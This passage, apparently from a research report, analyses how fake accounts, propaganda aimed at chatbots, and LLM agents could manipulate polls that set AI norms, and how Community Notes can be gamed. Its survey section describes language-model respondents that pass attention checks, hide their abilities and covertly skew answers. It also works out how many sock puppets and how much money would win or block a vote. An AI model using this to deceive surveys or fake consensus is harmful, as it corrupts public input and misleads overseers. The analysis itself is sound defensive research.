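The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. GDI's 70% is based on an even broader count, which includes answers that attributed the claim to Russian officials and warned that nobody had verified it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers. The reported rise from 34% in 2025 to 70% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that chatbots got worse.

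The most important difference was the subject matter. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited the Pravda network. Five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20 in another 160. GDI asked only about obscure topics, such as Russia's supposed capture of the village of Volnoye. The capture never happened, so mainstream outlets had not covered it. The choice of chatbot also mattered, since Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations that Alyukov and colleagues found, and ChatGPT and Gemini for none.

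Alyukov and colleagues call such a gap a "data void" and conclude that voids explain the citations better than grooming does. If grooming worked, they argue, the network should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They also note that its operators copy everything, whether or not the Western press has covered it, so they don't appear to be aiming at gaps. Both points are reasonable, but grooming and data voids are harder to separate than the article suggests, because mass copying would have the most effect where no other sources compete with it, even if nobody had aimed it there.

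Even 3.6 million articles a year are a very small share of the web. But Kremlin-aligned sites may supply nearly everything a chatbot can find about Volnoye, so for that question ν, the attacker's share of the signal in the averaging model, would be close to 1. Moral questions that millions of people argue about don't have this shortage of other sources. A norm that few people discuss could be much easier to flood, though none of these tests looked at norms.

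Blocking the sites may not keep their claims out of a model's answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from a European language model's training data. GDI tested blocking 191 sites in Claude's web searches. Without the block, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13), although 34 pairs are too few to be conclusive. NewsGuard had predicted this problem, since the same stories remain available from the outlets that the network copies.

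The total exposure could still be large. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The estimate assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots does so once a month, which is probably too low. It also assumes that 18% of answers on the war are Russian-influenced, a figure that comes from another organisation's tests and, like every other rate here, depends on the questions asked. Nobody has measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

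### Years of posting to almost no one

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that ran from 2014 to early 2020. In a 2020 report, Graphika, a company that maps online networks, traced more than 2,500 pieces of its content in seven languages on over 300 platforms. The operators forged letters and documents to set Western countries against one another. They typically created an account, posted once and abandoned it, which made the posts hard to link but kept any persona from building a following. Facebook removed a small group of the accounts in 2019, and researchers used those to find more of the operation. Hardly any of the posts attracted attention. The main exception was a leak of genuine papers on trade talks between Britain and the United States, which became an issue in the British election of December 2019.

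Spamouflage, a campaign promoting the Chinese government, had far more accounts but was hardly more successful. Graphika named it in 2019, and platforms have removed its accounts many times since. In August 2023 Meta took down about 7,700 Facebook accounts and over 900 pages, found related activity on more than 50 other platforms, and linked the operation to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The pages had roughly 560,000 followers, but many of these appeared to be fake accounts bought from commercial sellers, and Meta found no evidence of substantial engagement among real communities. The operation continued after each takedown because its operators kept making new accounts, but it never seems to have built an audience.

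The third case shows that democracies do this too. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East, many of them under invented names. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed almost five years of this activity in *Unheard Voice* (2022). Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later tied the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military. An operation that long could have outlasted a 24-month requirement twice over without persuading many people.

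These failures offer limited reassurance about the example rule, because an answer to an open poll counts as soon as it is submitted, while a Facebook post has to be read to have any effect. The rule also doesn't require the same people to answer each month, so even Secondary Infektion's disposable accounts could have added to the total.

### Gatekeepers, scrutiny and the campaigns nobody found

The campaigns that succeeded, or nearly did, had few people to win over. Jia Tan had to win over only Collin, Eostrix needed a majority of fewer than 130 voters, and the Croatian group needed a small set of administrative posts. Spamouflage, by contrast, needed attention from a huge public that could scroll past its posts. In the number of people an attacker must win over, a panel of 200 respondents with open enrolment looks more like a small Wikipedia than like Facebook.

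Scrutiny was weak in these cases. An overworked volunteer had little time to check a helper whose earlier work had been good. One persistent arbitrator stopped Eostrix. The global Wikimedia community let the Croatian group stay in power for years after the press had exposed it. Large platforms, by contrast, employ teams to look for coordinated accounts, and those teams find many of them.

Doing useful work may also have helped. Tan wrote code that the project wanted, and the Eostrix account did maintenance that other editors valued. This work was the part of both disguises that took the most effort, at least before AI systems could easily keep up a persona. But the cases are too few and too different to show which factor was decisive. The campaigns that failed also attempted something harder, since moving public opinion in several countries is a much bigger task than becoming a co-maintainer.

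The record also contains only campaigns that somebody discovered. If investigators eventually find a fraction d of all long campaigns, five known cases would imply ten in total when d is 50% and 100 when it is 5%. Nobody knows d, and it is probably lowest for the most careful attackers. Platforms' takedown reports overrepresent the networks they are good at finding, so the known failures probably make attackers look clumsier than they are. We also can't estimate q, the monthly risk of a takedown, from the known cases, because the campaigns that survived undetected are missing from the sample.

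Two of the attackers who nearly succeeded were exposed when they tried to use the trust they had earned. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, which led Freund to investigate, and Eostrix's candidacy made an existing suspicion urgent. An attacker who only answers a monthly poll never has to do anything that noticeable.

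## How many fake members does it take to win a group, or to block one?

In the example, honest support for the attacker's proposal is 45% in all five groups, and four of them have to reach 60%. Simple algebra gives the number of sock puppets needed in each group, which depends on the group's size.

### Winning

Take a group with n honest respondents, of whom a share p support the change. The attacker adds x sock puppets that all answer yes. There are now np + x supporters among n + x respondents, so support reaches the threshold θ when

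(np + x)/(n + x) = θ.

Multiplying out gives np + x = θn + θx, and solving for x gives

x = n(θ − p)/(1 − θ).

With p at 45% and θ at 60%, x is 0.375n. This is well above 15% of n, the gap between p and θ, because every fake account also enlarges the group. The attacker needs 375 fakes in each group of 1,000, 188 in the group of 500, 113 in the group of 300 and 75 in the group of 200. The four groups that need the fewest fakes take 751 in total. A cautious attacker would leave a margin for bad months, and aiming for 65% in the same four groups takes 1,145.

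If the rule tested only the total, lifting 3,000 respondents from 45% to 60% would take 1,125 fakes. With the breadth requirement, the attacker needs a third fewer, because they can skip one of the large groups. The requirement helps the developer when honest support is lopsided. In the earlier case of 80% support in the two largest groups and 30% in the others, passing a test on the total takes no fakes, while passing the four-group rule takes 375 (225 in the group of 300 and 150 in the group of 200). Breadth requirements are therefore a good defence against a faction that is strong in a few places, but a much weaker one against someone who can invent members anywhere.

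They also draw attackers to the smallest groups, because one fake among 200 people shifts the result about as much as five among 1,000. If the developer added a panel of 50 for a minority that larger groups would otherwise outvote, an attacker could win that panel with 19 fakes. Yet small minorities are among the people a breadth requirement is most meant to protect.

The number of fake members an attacker needs depends on how many people are enrolled, not how many are polled. If the developer drew 200 respondents at random from 20,000 members, the attacker would need 7,500 fake members to expect the same share of the sample.

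### Blocking

Now suppose a reform has 70% honest support in every group and would pass after 24 months. An opponent adds x sock puppets that all answer no. There are still np supporters, but out of n + x respondents, so support falls below the threshold when np/(n + x) < θ, which rearranges to

x > n(p/θ − 1).

At these values the opponent needs more than n/6 fakes, which is 34 in the group of 200 and 51 in the group of 300. The rule allows only one group to fail, so these 85 accounts are enough to spoil the month.

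Blocking takes far fewer fake members than winning, even when honest support is equally far from the threshold. Blocking takes 85 when honest support is 70%, 10 points above the threshold, and winning takes 751 when it is 45%, 15 points below. If honest support were 75%, blocking would still take only 127. A blocker needs only two groups and can choose the two smallest, while a winner needs four. When the threshold is above 50%, it also takes fewer fake members to lower support by a percentage point than to raise it by one.

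Requiring more groups makes winning harder and blocking easier:

| Groups that must pass | Fakes needed to win from 45% | Fakes needed to block at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 376 | 169 |
| 4 of 5 | 751 | 85 |
| 5 of 5 | 1,126 | 34 |

The duration requirement widens the gap between winning a group and blocking one. A campaign to win the group needs its 751 accounts to answer in 24 consecutive months, about 18,000 answers in all. A campaign to block it needs its 85 accounts to answer only once every two years to keep resetting the count. Takedowns also hurt the winning campaign much more, because the blocking campaign has already reset the count by the time anyone investigates. That reset stands unless the developer recalculates the month without the false answers.

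Even if every honest respondent favoured the reform, 134 fakes in the group of 200 and 201 in the group of 300 would stop it.

A developer who fears bad changes more than delays might accept this asymmetry. It is harder to accept if the existing norm is one of the moral errors that Qiu and colleagues worry about, because those who benefit from the error can then easily protect it.

### Why false identities are hard to keep out

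A *Sybil attack* is the use of many false identities to gain influence in a system. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur about networks in which computers store copies of each other's files. Keeping a file on several machines protects it only if the machines really are separate. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to match each identity to one participant, an attacker can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large network could meet in practice.

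In his proofs, two identities show that they are distinct by doing something together that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. But participants have unequal resources, so someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as ten members. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, there is no limit to how many identities an attacker can create, because the same equipment can be used for one test after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because if q vouchers are enough, an attacker with q accepted identities can admit as many more as they like.

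A poll that stays open for a month gives one person time to respond under many identities. If the questionnaire takes ten minutes, one person could fill in all 751 copies in about 125 hours. Identity checks could provide an authority to confirm that each member is a different person, but open enrolment has no such authority.

### Voting when some of the voters are fake

If a developer can't keep every fake out, the rule has to tolerate some. Early results were discouraging. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues studied voting rules that give nobody a reason to create false identities. They found that such a rule can follow the voters only when they all agree, and otherwise has to pick a winner at random.

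Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoided that result by treating the status quo differently from the other options. The idea comes from Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, who argue that every vote should include the option of leaving things as they are. A rule that is unsure what honest voters want can then fall back on the status quo instead of a lottery. Shahaf and colleagues ask for two properties:

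- **Safety.** Fake voters cannot change the status quo against the will of the honest voters.
- **Liveness.** Honest voters can change the status quo even if every fake voter opposes them.

A rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe, so safety is worth little without liveness.

Let σ be the share of all voters who are fake. For safety, consider the worst case, in which every fake votes for the change. If exactly half the honest voters agree, total support is

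σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2.

The lowest threshold that guarantees an honest majority is 1/2 + σ/2. Any support above that level must include more than half of the honest voters.

For liveness, reverse the fakes' votes. If every honest voter supports the change and every fake opposes it, total support is 1 − σ. This exceeds the threshold when

1 − σ > 1/2 + σ/2, which simplifies to σ < 1/3.

Above one third, the fakes still cannot force a change through, but they can veto any change. Well before that point, they can make reform very hard:

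| Share of fakes, σ | Safe threshold | Honest support needed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | Impossible |

The example rule's 60% threshold is therefore safe as long as fakes make up no more than 20% of a group. The attacker who adds 0.375n accounts to a group controls 27% of its members, enough to pass a change that only 45% of the honest members support.

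Safety here means protecting a bare majority of honest voters. If the designer wants to guarantee 60% honest support, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.6 + 0.4σ. When every fake member votes no, honest voters can meet that threshold only if σ is below about 29%. Requiring more honest support therefore makes it possible for fewer fakes to block a proposal.

All of this assumes that every honest voter votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, dropped that assumption. They let μ be the share of the whole population, fakes included, who are honest but do not vote, and assumed that fakes always vote. A rule can then be both safe and live only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% fakes, fewer than 35% can abstain. The condition is strict because the abstainers might all prefer the status quo. If abstention is random, so that abstainers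 have similar views to honest voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, so fakes must cast less than a third of the votes. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can do better in either case.

Turnout in real votes can be far too low to meet the stricter condition. In a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. With that many abstentions, no rule could offer both guarantees even if there were no fakes. A panel with open enrolment probably has the same problem, since most members of a region or a faith will never sign up and those who do may differ from the rest. The guarantees then cover the honest people on the panel but give little assurance about the group they are supposed to represent.

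### When nobody knows how many fakes there are

The safe threshold depends on σ, which attackers try to hide. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for error. Suppose a developer checks 100 respondents and finds five fakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of fakes could be about 10%, so the threshold should be 55%. But if the checkers recognise only half the fakes, the true share could be about 20%, and the threshold should be 60%. Sampling more people reduces the error from chance but not the error from missed fakes, which matters much more against a careful attacker.

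Underestimating the number of fake members lets bad changes through, while overestimating it stops good ones. A blocker can exploit overestimation by adding fakes that look suspicious enough to raise the estimate but not enough for the developer to remove them. These fakes vote no and also raise the threshold for approval.

The average share of fakes across groups can be badly misleading. If 100 fakes join the 3,000 honest respondents, they make up 3.2% of the total, which suggests a threshold of 51.6%. But if all 100 join the group of 200, they make up a third of it, and at a 51.6% threshold they could carry it with the support of just over 27% of its honest members. Estimating σ separately for each group would reveal the problem, if the checks worked, but wouldn't solve it, because no threshold gives both safety and liveness when a third of a group is fake. Another 150 fakes would do the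 same to the group of 300, so 250 accounts could permanently veto any change under a rule that needs four of the five groups and sets a safe threshold in each.

Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that one attacker controls all the fakes. Many fake respondents just want to be paid and don't care what the poll finds. Their answers add noise or shared biases, which cause problems but don't give them the power to block a result.

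### Millions of invented commenters

In the largest known case of fake public support in an official consultation, far more than one third of the comments were fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million, and New York's Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

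More than 8.5 million of those came from a repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. Its contractors were supposed to find real people who agreed to sign, but most invented the consent and used real people's names and addresses. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

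The commission was not counting votes, so the fakes did not decide the outcome the way they could under a norm update rule. But one student with no institution behind him supplied about a third of the responses to a national consultation. The industry campaign is more worrying for breadth requirements, because anyone with a list of real names and addresses can spread false support across the country's regions as evenly as they like.

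### AI systems that answer surveys

A comment on a regulation needs little more than a name and some text, while a survey can include follow-up questions and attention checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether these still catch fake respondents. He built a program that assigns a language model an age, income, education, state and party, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and has it complete a survey as that person.

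The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and cost about $0.05 per survey. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

Westwood then told the model to favour one party but report its assigned party affiliation accurately. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents stayed about the same. But support for the Republican candidate in a hypothetical 2028 election rose from 38.3% without the instruction to 97.3% when the model was told to favour Republicans, and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. An attacker needs this behaviour to defeat a breadth requirement based on what people say about themselves, since each fake remains a plausible member of its group while answering as instructed.

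He also calculated how many such respondents it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader outside the margin of error. These numbers are small because the race was close. To move a group by 15 points, an attacker needs fakes to make up more than a quarter of the panel, however convincing they are.

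Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a managed panel. Good panels track each member's devices and behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across accounts, so a fake member has to build a believable history. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific while another used to advise it. The objection is still a good one, especially for a rule requiring 24 months of support. Westwood himself noted that an attacker would need panel accounts and have to be selected for the poll, and that panels with open enrolment were most at risk.

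The best field evidence so far is in between. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of AI agents. They kept the five that caught many agents but few humans, including measures of typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on CloudResearch's MTurk service.

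Someone who pastes in an answer can also fail, so a failure doesn't prove that the respondent is an AI agent. If every failure were a fake working for the same attacker, the lowest failure rate would require a threshold of 53%, and no threshold would be enough at the highest rate. Suspected fakes can also change a result when there is no known attacker. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did, which raised the MTurk average well above that of the in-person group. When the researchers excluded the failures, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

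Independent experts built six agents without knowing the tests, and all six were caught every time. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught, although the expert did not try to beat one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that undetected agents of this kind are unlikely to be common, because nobody could make money from them.

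That reasoning is convincing about fraudsters who want the participation fee, but less convincing about a patient attacker who wants to change the norm and would regard $6.23 as an expense. If a monthly poll reused its tests, the attacker would also have two years to learn them, so the researchers' advice to keep varying the tests seems even more important here than in ordinary surveys.

Small groups remain vulnerable even to careless fakes. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that most of the responses came from AI. A jump that large is obvious, but an attacker who needed only 19 fakes in a panel of 50 could add one a month and finish in under two years.

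### The same organiser on both sides

A breadth requirement counts each group's agreement as separate evidence. If one organiser runs accounts in several groups, those accounts' agreement is a single piece of evidence counted several times. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran false social media accounts, showed that one organiser can maintain personas on opposite sides of a bitter argument.

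*Acting the Part* (Arif, Stewart and Starbird, 2018) examines Twitter conversations from 2016 about police shootings and the Black Lives Matter movement. Its map of retweets shows two largely separate clusters of accounts, one supporting the movement and the other hostile to it. Russia's Internet Research Agency had accounts in both. Some posed as Black activists and others as conservative Americans, and they used their side's language and symbols well enough that real users shared their posts.

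These accounts were pushing the two sides further apart. Someone attacking a norm would instead need personas on opposite sides to agree about one thing while still disagreeing about the rest, as Westwood's program did when it kept its party and changed its vote. If people join groups by declaring who they are, each persona needs little more than a consistent profile. This may be harder when the system infers the groups from behaviour, because each persona then has to behave like a member of its group.

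Later studies found little sign that the agency changed anyone's mind. Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users for about a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the contents of their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts, and that exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Neither study can exclude small effects, and Bail and colleagues began theirs after the agency's best-known campaign was over.

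## Can agreement be faked when the system infers who disagrees with whom?

Disguise is harder when a developer infers respondents' groups from their other answers, because a sock puppet then needs a record of behaving like a member of the group it imitates. Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-studied system that infers viewpoints this way. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar ones.

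### How X scores a note

Raters choose "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's bridging algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

- μ is the average rating across all users and notes.
- i_u is how generous or harsh user u tends to be.
- i_n is the note's score, meaning the support for it that the other terms do not explain.
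- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Each is a single number, positive or negative, and their product is positive when the two have the same sign.

The algorithm starts with only a record of who rated what. It then uses matrix factorisation to search for the values that best predict those ratings, with a penalty on large values. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar values of f_u. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the sign of f_u is arbitrary, so a positive value doesn't stand for either political camp. Still, the f_u axis usually follows political orientation.

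Once the users' values are known, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to a scatter of points. Each rater is a point whose horizontal position is their viewpoint and whose height is their rating minus μ and i_u. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n, the note's score. This score is roughly how a neutral person would rate the note, and X displays the note only if the score is above about 0.40.

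Take a note with 70 ratings, close to the average, from users whose viewpoints are all either −0.5 or +0.5. With μ and i_u both at a typical 0.17, "Helpful" has a height of 0.66 and "Not Helpful" a height of −0.34. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the penalty weights as 0.15 for i_n and 0.03 for f_n. Those figures lead to the following scores:

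| The 70 ratings | Score i_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 "Helpful" from −0.5 | 0.28 | No |
| 35 "Helpful" from −0.5, 35 "Not Helpful" from +0.5 | 0.14 | No |
| 35 "Helpful" from −0.5, 35 "Helpful" from +0.5 | 0.57 | Yes |

X would not display the first note even though nobody has criticised it. Its support could mean that the note is good or that it is slanted towards the people who rated it. Because the penalty on slant is lower, the best fit attributes more than half of the support to the slant term, f_u·f_n. Even a million more supporters at −0.5 would not lift i_n above 0.30. A faction that would easily win a vote decided by total support therefore can't get a note displayed by numbers alone.

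### How an attacker can manufacture a viewpoint

Now suppose that three apparent opponents, accounts at +0.5, also rate the first note "Helpful". The line becomes flatter because the note now has some support on both sides, and i_n rises from 0.28 to 0.42, an increase that a million allies could not produce.

These three accounts need not belong to real opponents. An account's inferred viewpoint is only a summary of its past ratings, so anyone who controls the ratings can manufacture the viewpoint. This is the central finding of *Gaming Consensus* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues. They used X's public data from January 2025, which contains 126.9 million ratings and 1.85 million notes. In a simulation, they added 100 false accounts, gave each one ratings on 100 existing notes, and reran the matrix factorisation. The false accounts' inferred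 viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, compared with about −1 to 1 for real users.

A fake account may not need to resemble an opponent. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty on large values keeps a user's viewpoint near zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it. A newcomer therefore looks neutral, and ratings from neutral users strongly affect i_n. In the example, nine neutral-looking accounts would lift the first note above 0.40.

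Selvam and colleagues also estimated how many added ratings it would take to lift each real note above the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift above 0.40:

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
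| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes the attacker can reach the full range of real viewpoints, which the simulated accounts did not. The better-supported figure for the lower half is 7.0%. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold, and the attacker could not push notes that raters clearly disliked over it. A low score also doesn't mean a note is wrong, since many accurate notes never attract enough support from both sides.

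The number of false accounts needed also depends on whether real opponents have rated the note. In the example, three accounts at +0.5 were enough because no real users at that position had rated it. For the second note, which 35 real users at +0.5 had marked "Not Helpful", the attacker would need 48. Disguise is therefore most useful when few real users on one side of a dispute have rated the note.

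### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

The earlier note, whose 70 supporters are all at −0.5, has a score of 0.28. Adding one person at −1 who marks it "Not Helpful" raises the score to 0.33, whereas a "Helpful" rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.29.

The line has to stay close to the 70 points at −0.5 while tilting down towards the new low point at −1, so it pivots around −0.5 and its height at zero rises. The new rater is further out on the supporters' side but dislikes the note, so shared slant explains the support less well, and the best fit attributes more of that support to i_n.

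Selvam and colleagues proved that a vote against a change can raise its score only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. The lay summary of *Gaming Consensus* calls such cases unusual. The effect is more troubling as a flaw in the score than as a tool for attackers, because a person who sincerely opposes a change should not help it pass by voting against it. A developer who used the same formula for norms would need to check for this effect.

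### What a false consensus costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v·n_a·c_a + n_v·c_v.

Here c_m is the cost of training a model to predict how the algorithm will score notes, n_v is the number of ratings needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating, c_a is the cost of keeping an account eligible, and c_v is the cost of casting one rating. They put c_m at about zero, because X publishes its code and rating data. An eligible account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month in the United States. A rating takes about ten seconds, or $0.05 at California's minimum wage. For ten ratings from ten accounts, the total is

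0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

This estimate is probably too low. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180 instead of $30. Building the accounts' histories would add $50 in labour, at 100 ratings each and the same wage. But even $230 is a trivial sum for a government or a company.

More importantly, the equation covers only the core algorithm and omits X's other safeguards. One safeguard looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint axis, which would raise the three accounts in the example to four. According to Selvam and colleagues, the four-rating rule makes the attack only slightly harder because the attacker already has accounts on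 both sides, while the check for similar ratings is the best suited to detecting this kind of attack, especially if the attacker reuses accounts. Displaying a bad note also attracts new ratings from real people, who may push its score back down.

An attacker might care about only one norm, so the attacker's accounts would have fewer chances to reveal themselves by voting together on many proposals. On that norm, they would vote just as sincere supporters do.

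As part of the research, X deployed another defence called population sample filtering. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, while others choose what to rate. The filter calculates a second score using only the ratings that X requested, and blocks the note from display if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can send ten accounts to a chosen note but can't decide which accounts X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten in the sample, and the account costs would rise from $30 to $3,000. This hundredfold increase illustrates the cost equation and doesn't measure how the filter performs on X.

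Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth, Selvam, was an intern on the team. This let them deploy a fix before publishing the weakness, and it also gives them an interest in presenting the remaining risk as manageable. Other researchers can check the analysis of the core algorithm using X's published code and ratings, but they would probably find it harder to judge how well the deployed filter works.

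### Hiding a note without any disguise

An attacker can keep a helpful note hidden without imitating the other side, because a bridging algorithm requires support from both sides and either one can block a note by refusing it. As with group thresholds, blocking a note takes less effort than getting one approved. Suppose all 70 raters in the example, 35 on each side, mark a note "Helpful", giving it a score of 0.57. If 25 accounts at +0.5 then mark it "Not Helpful", its score will fall below 0.40.

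Truong and colleagues studied suppression on a larger scale, using simulated ratings because nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes. They created 20,000 notes, each with a set helpfulness and bias, and 10,750 raters, each with a set generosity and bias. They generated about 1.84 million ratings in a pattern copied from X's data, ran X's open-source code on them, and compared its decisions with the true values. Even with no bad raters, the code failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in their baseline setting.

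They then turned some raters into saboteurs, who rated honestly except when a note was helpful enough to publish and leaned in the direction they wanted to suppress. Suppression of the targeted notes began to rise when saboteurs made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, none of the helpful targeted notes appeared, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. The paper's range of 5% to 20% comes from repeating the test in different populations. Suppression took the fewest saboteurs when honest raters were polarised and chose notes according to their slant, and the most when they were neither polarised nor selective.

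X's code includes a filter that removes raters whose judgements match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while saboteurs were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their judgements began to match. Even when the filter removed many of the coordinated saboteurs, most of the raters it removed were honest. A norm update rule that removed respondents for disagreeing with past outcomes could fail in the same way.

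The 5% figure would be about 58,000 of the roughly 1.15 million raters in the data, far more than the ten accounts in *Gaming Consensus*, but the two attacks have different aims. The saboteurs in the simulation are ordinary raters, chosen at random, who together suppress an entire class of notes. The attackers in *Gaming Consensus* concentrate on one note, which is closer to what someone trying to block a single norm change would do.

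Truong and colleagues' simulation assumed, as the algorithm does, that one number captures each person's bias, and they had to guess how real raters decide. They argue that the one-number assumption makes the simulation an easy test for the algorithm, since real people disagree along many lines. The simulation doesn't show how often X suffers such attacks or how well X's newer safeguards would stop them. The attack would also leave a trace, because the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation.

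Goyal and colleagues started their test from real ratings instead, about 45 million of them from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters from the same side and had each group mark high-scoring notes from the other side "Not Helpful". Each targeted note already had at least 200 ratings. The notes' scores moved by about 0.3 standard deviations with groups of 10 and by nearly 0.6 with groups of 80. This supports the simulation's finding that one-sided votes can lower scores, though the researchers did not count how many notes X would have stopped displaying.

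Goyal and colleagues also tried a defence that gives more weight to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, tracked notes' scores. It reduced the squared movement of the targeted scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. In a separate test, the method gave raters who behaved badly throughout about half the weight of honest ones. A patient attacker could avoid most of this reduction in weight by answering sensibly for years and lying only about the targeted norm.

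A few people can strongly affect the results without any hidden plan. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's production code after removing the most active raters, from the top 10 to the top 10,000. Some notes changed status in every simulation. A developer who saw a small group swing a norm update would therefore need more evidence before treating the group as an attacker.

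### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

The publication Indicator reported what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During Britain's 2024 election campaign, five accounts worked to remove corrective notes from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They marked 97% of the corrective notes on these posts as unhelpful. They also wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

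An unusually high share of the corrective notes on these posts lost their "Helpful" status, and Indicator concluded that even a small group can be relatively effective. This is plausible because a note just above the 0.40 threshold needs only a small push to fall below it. In an appendix, Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many displayed notes below the threshold. In some cases, X hides a note displayed at 0.40 only after it falls below 0.39, but that 0.01 gap is very small.

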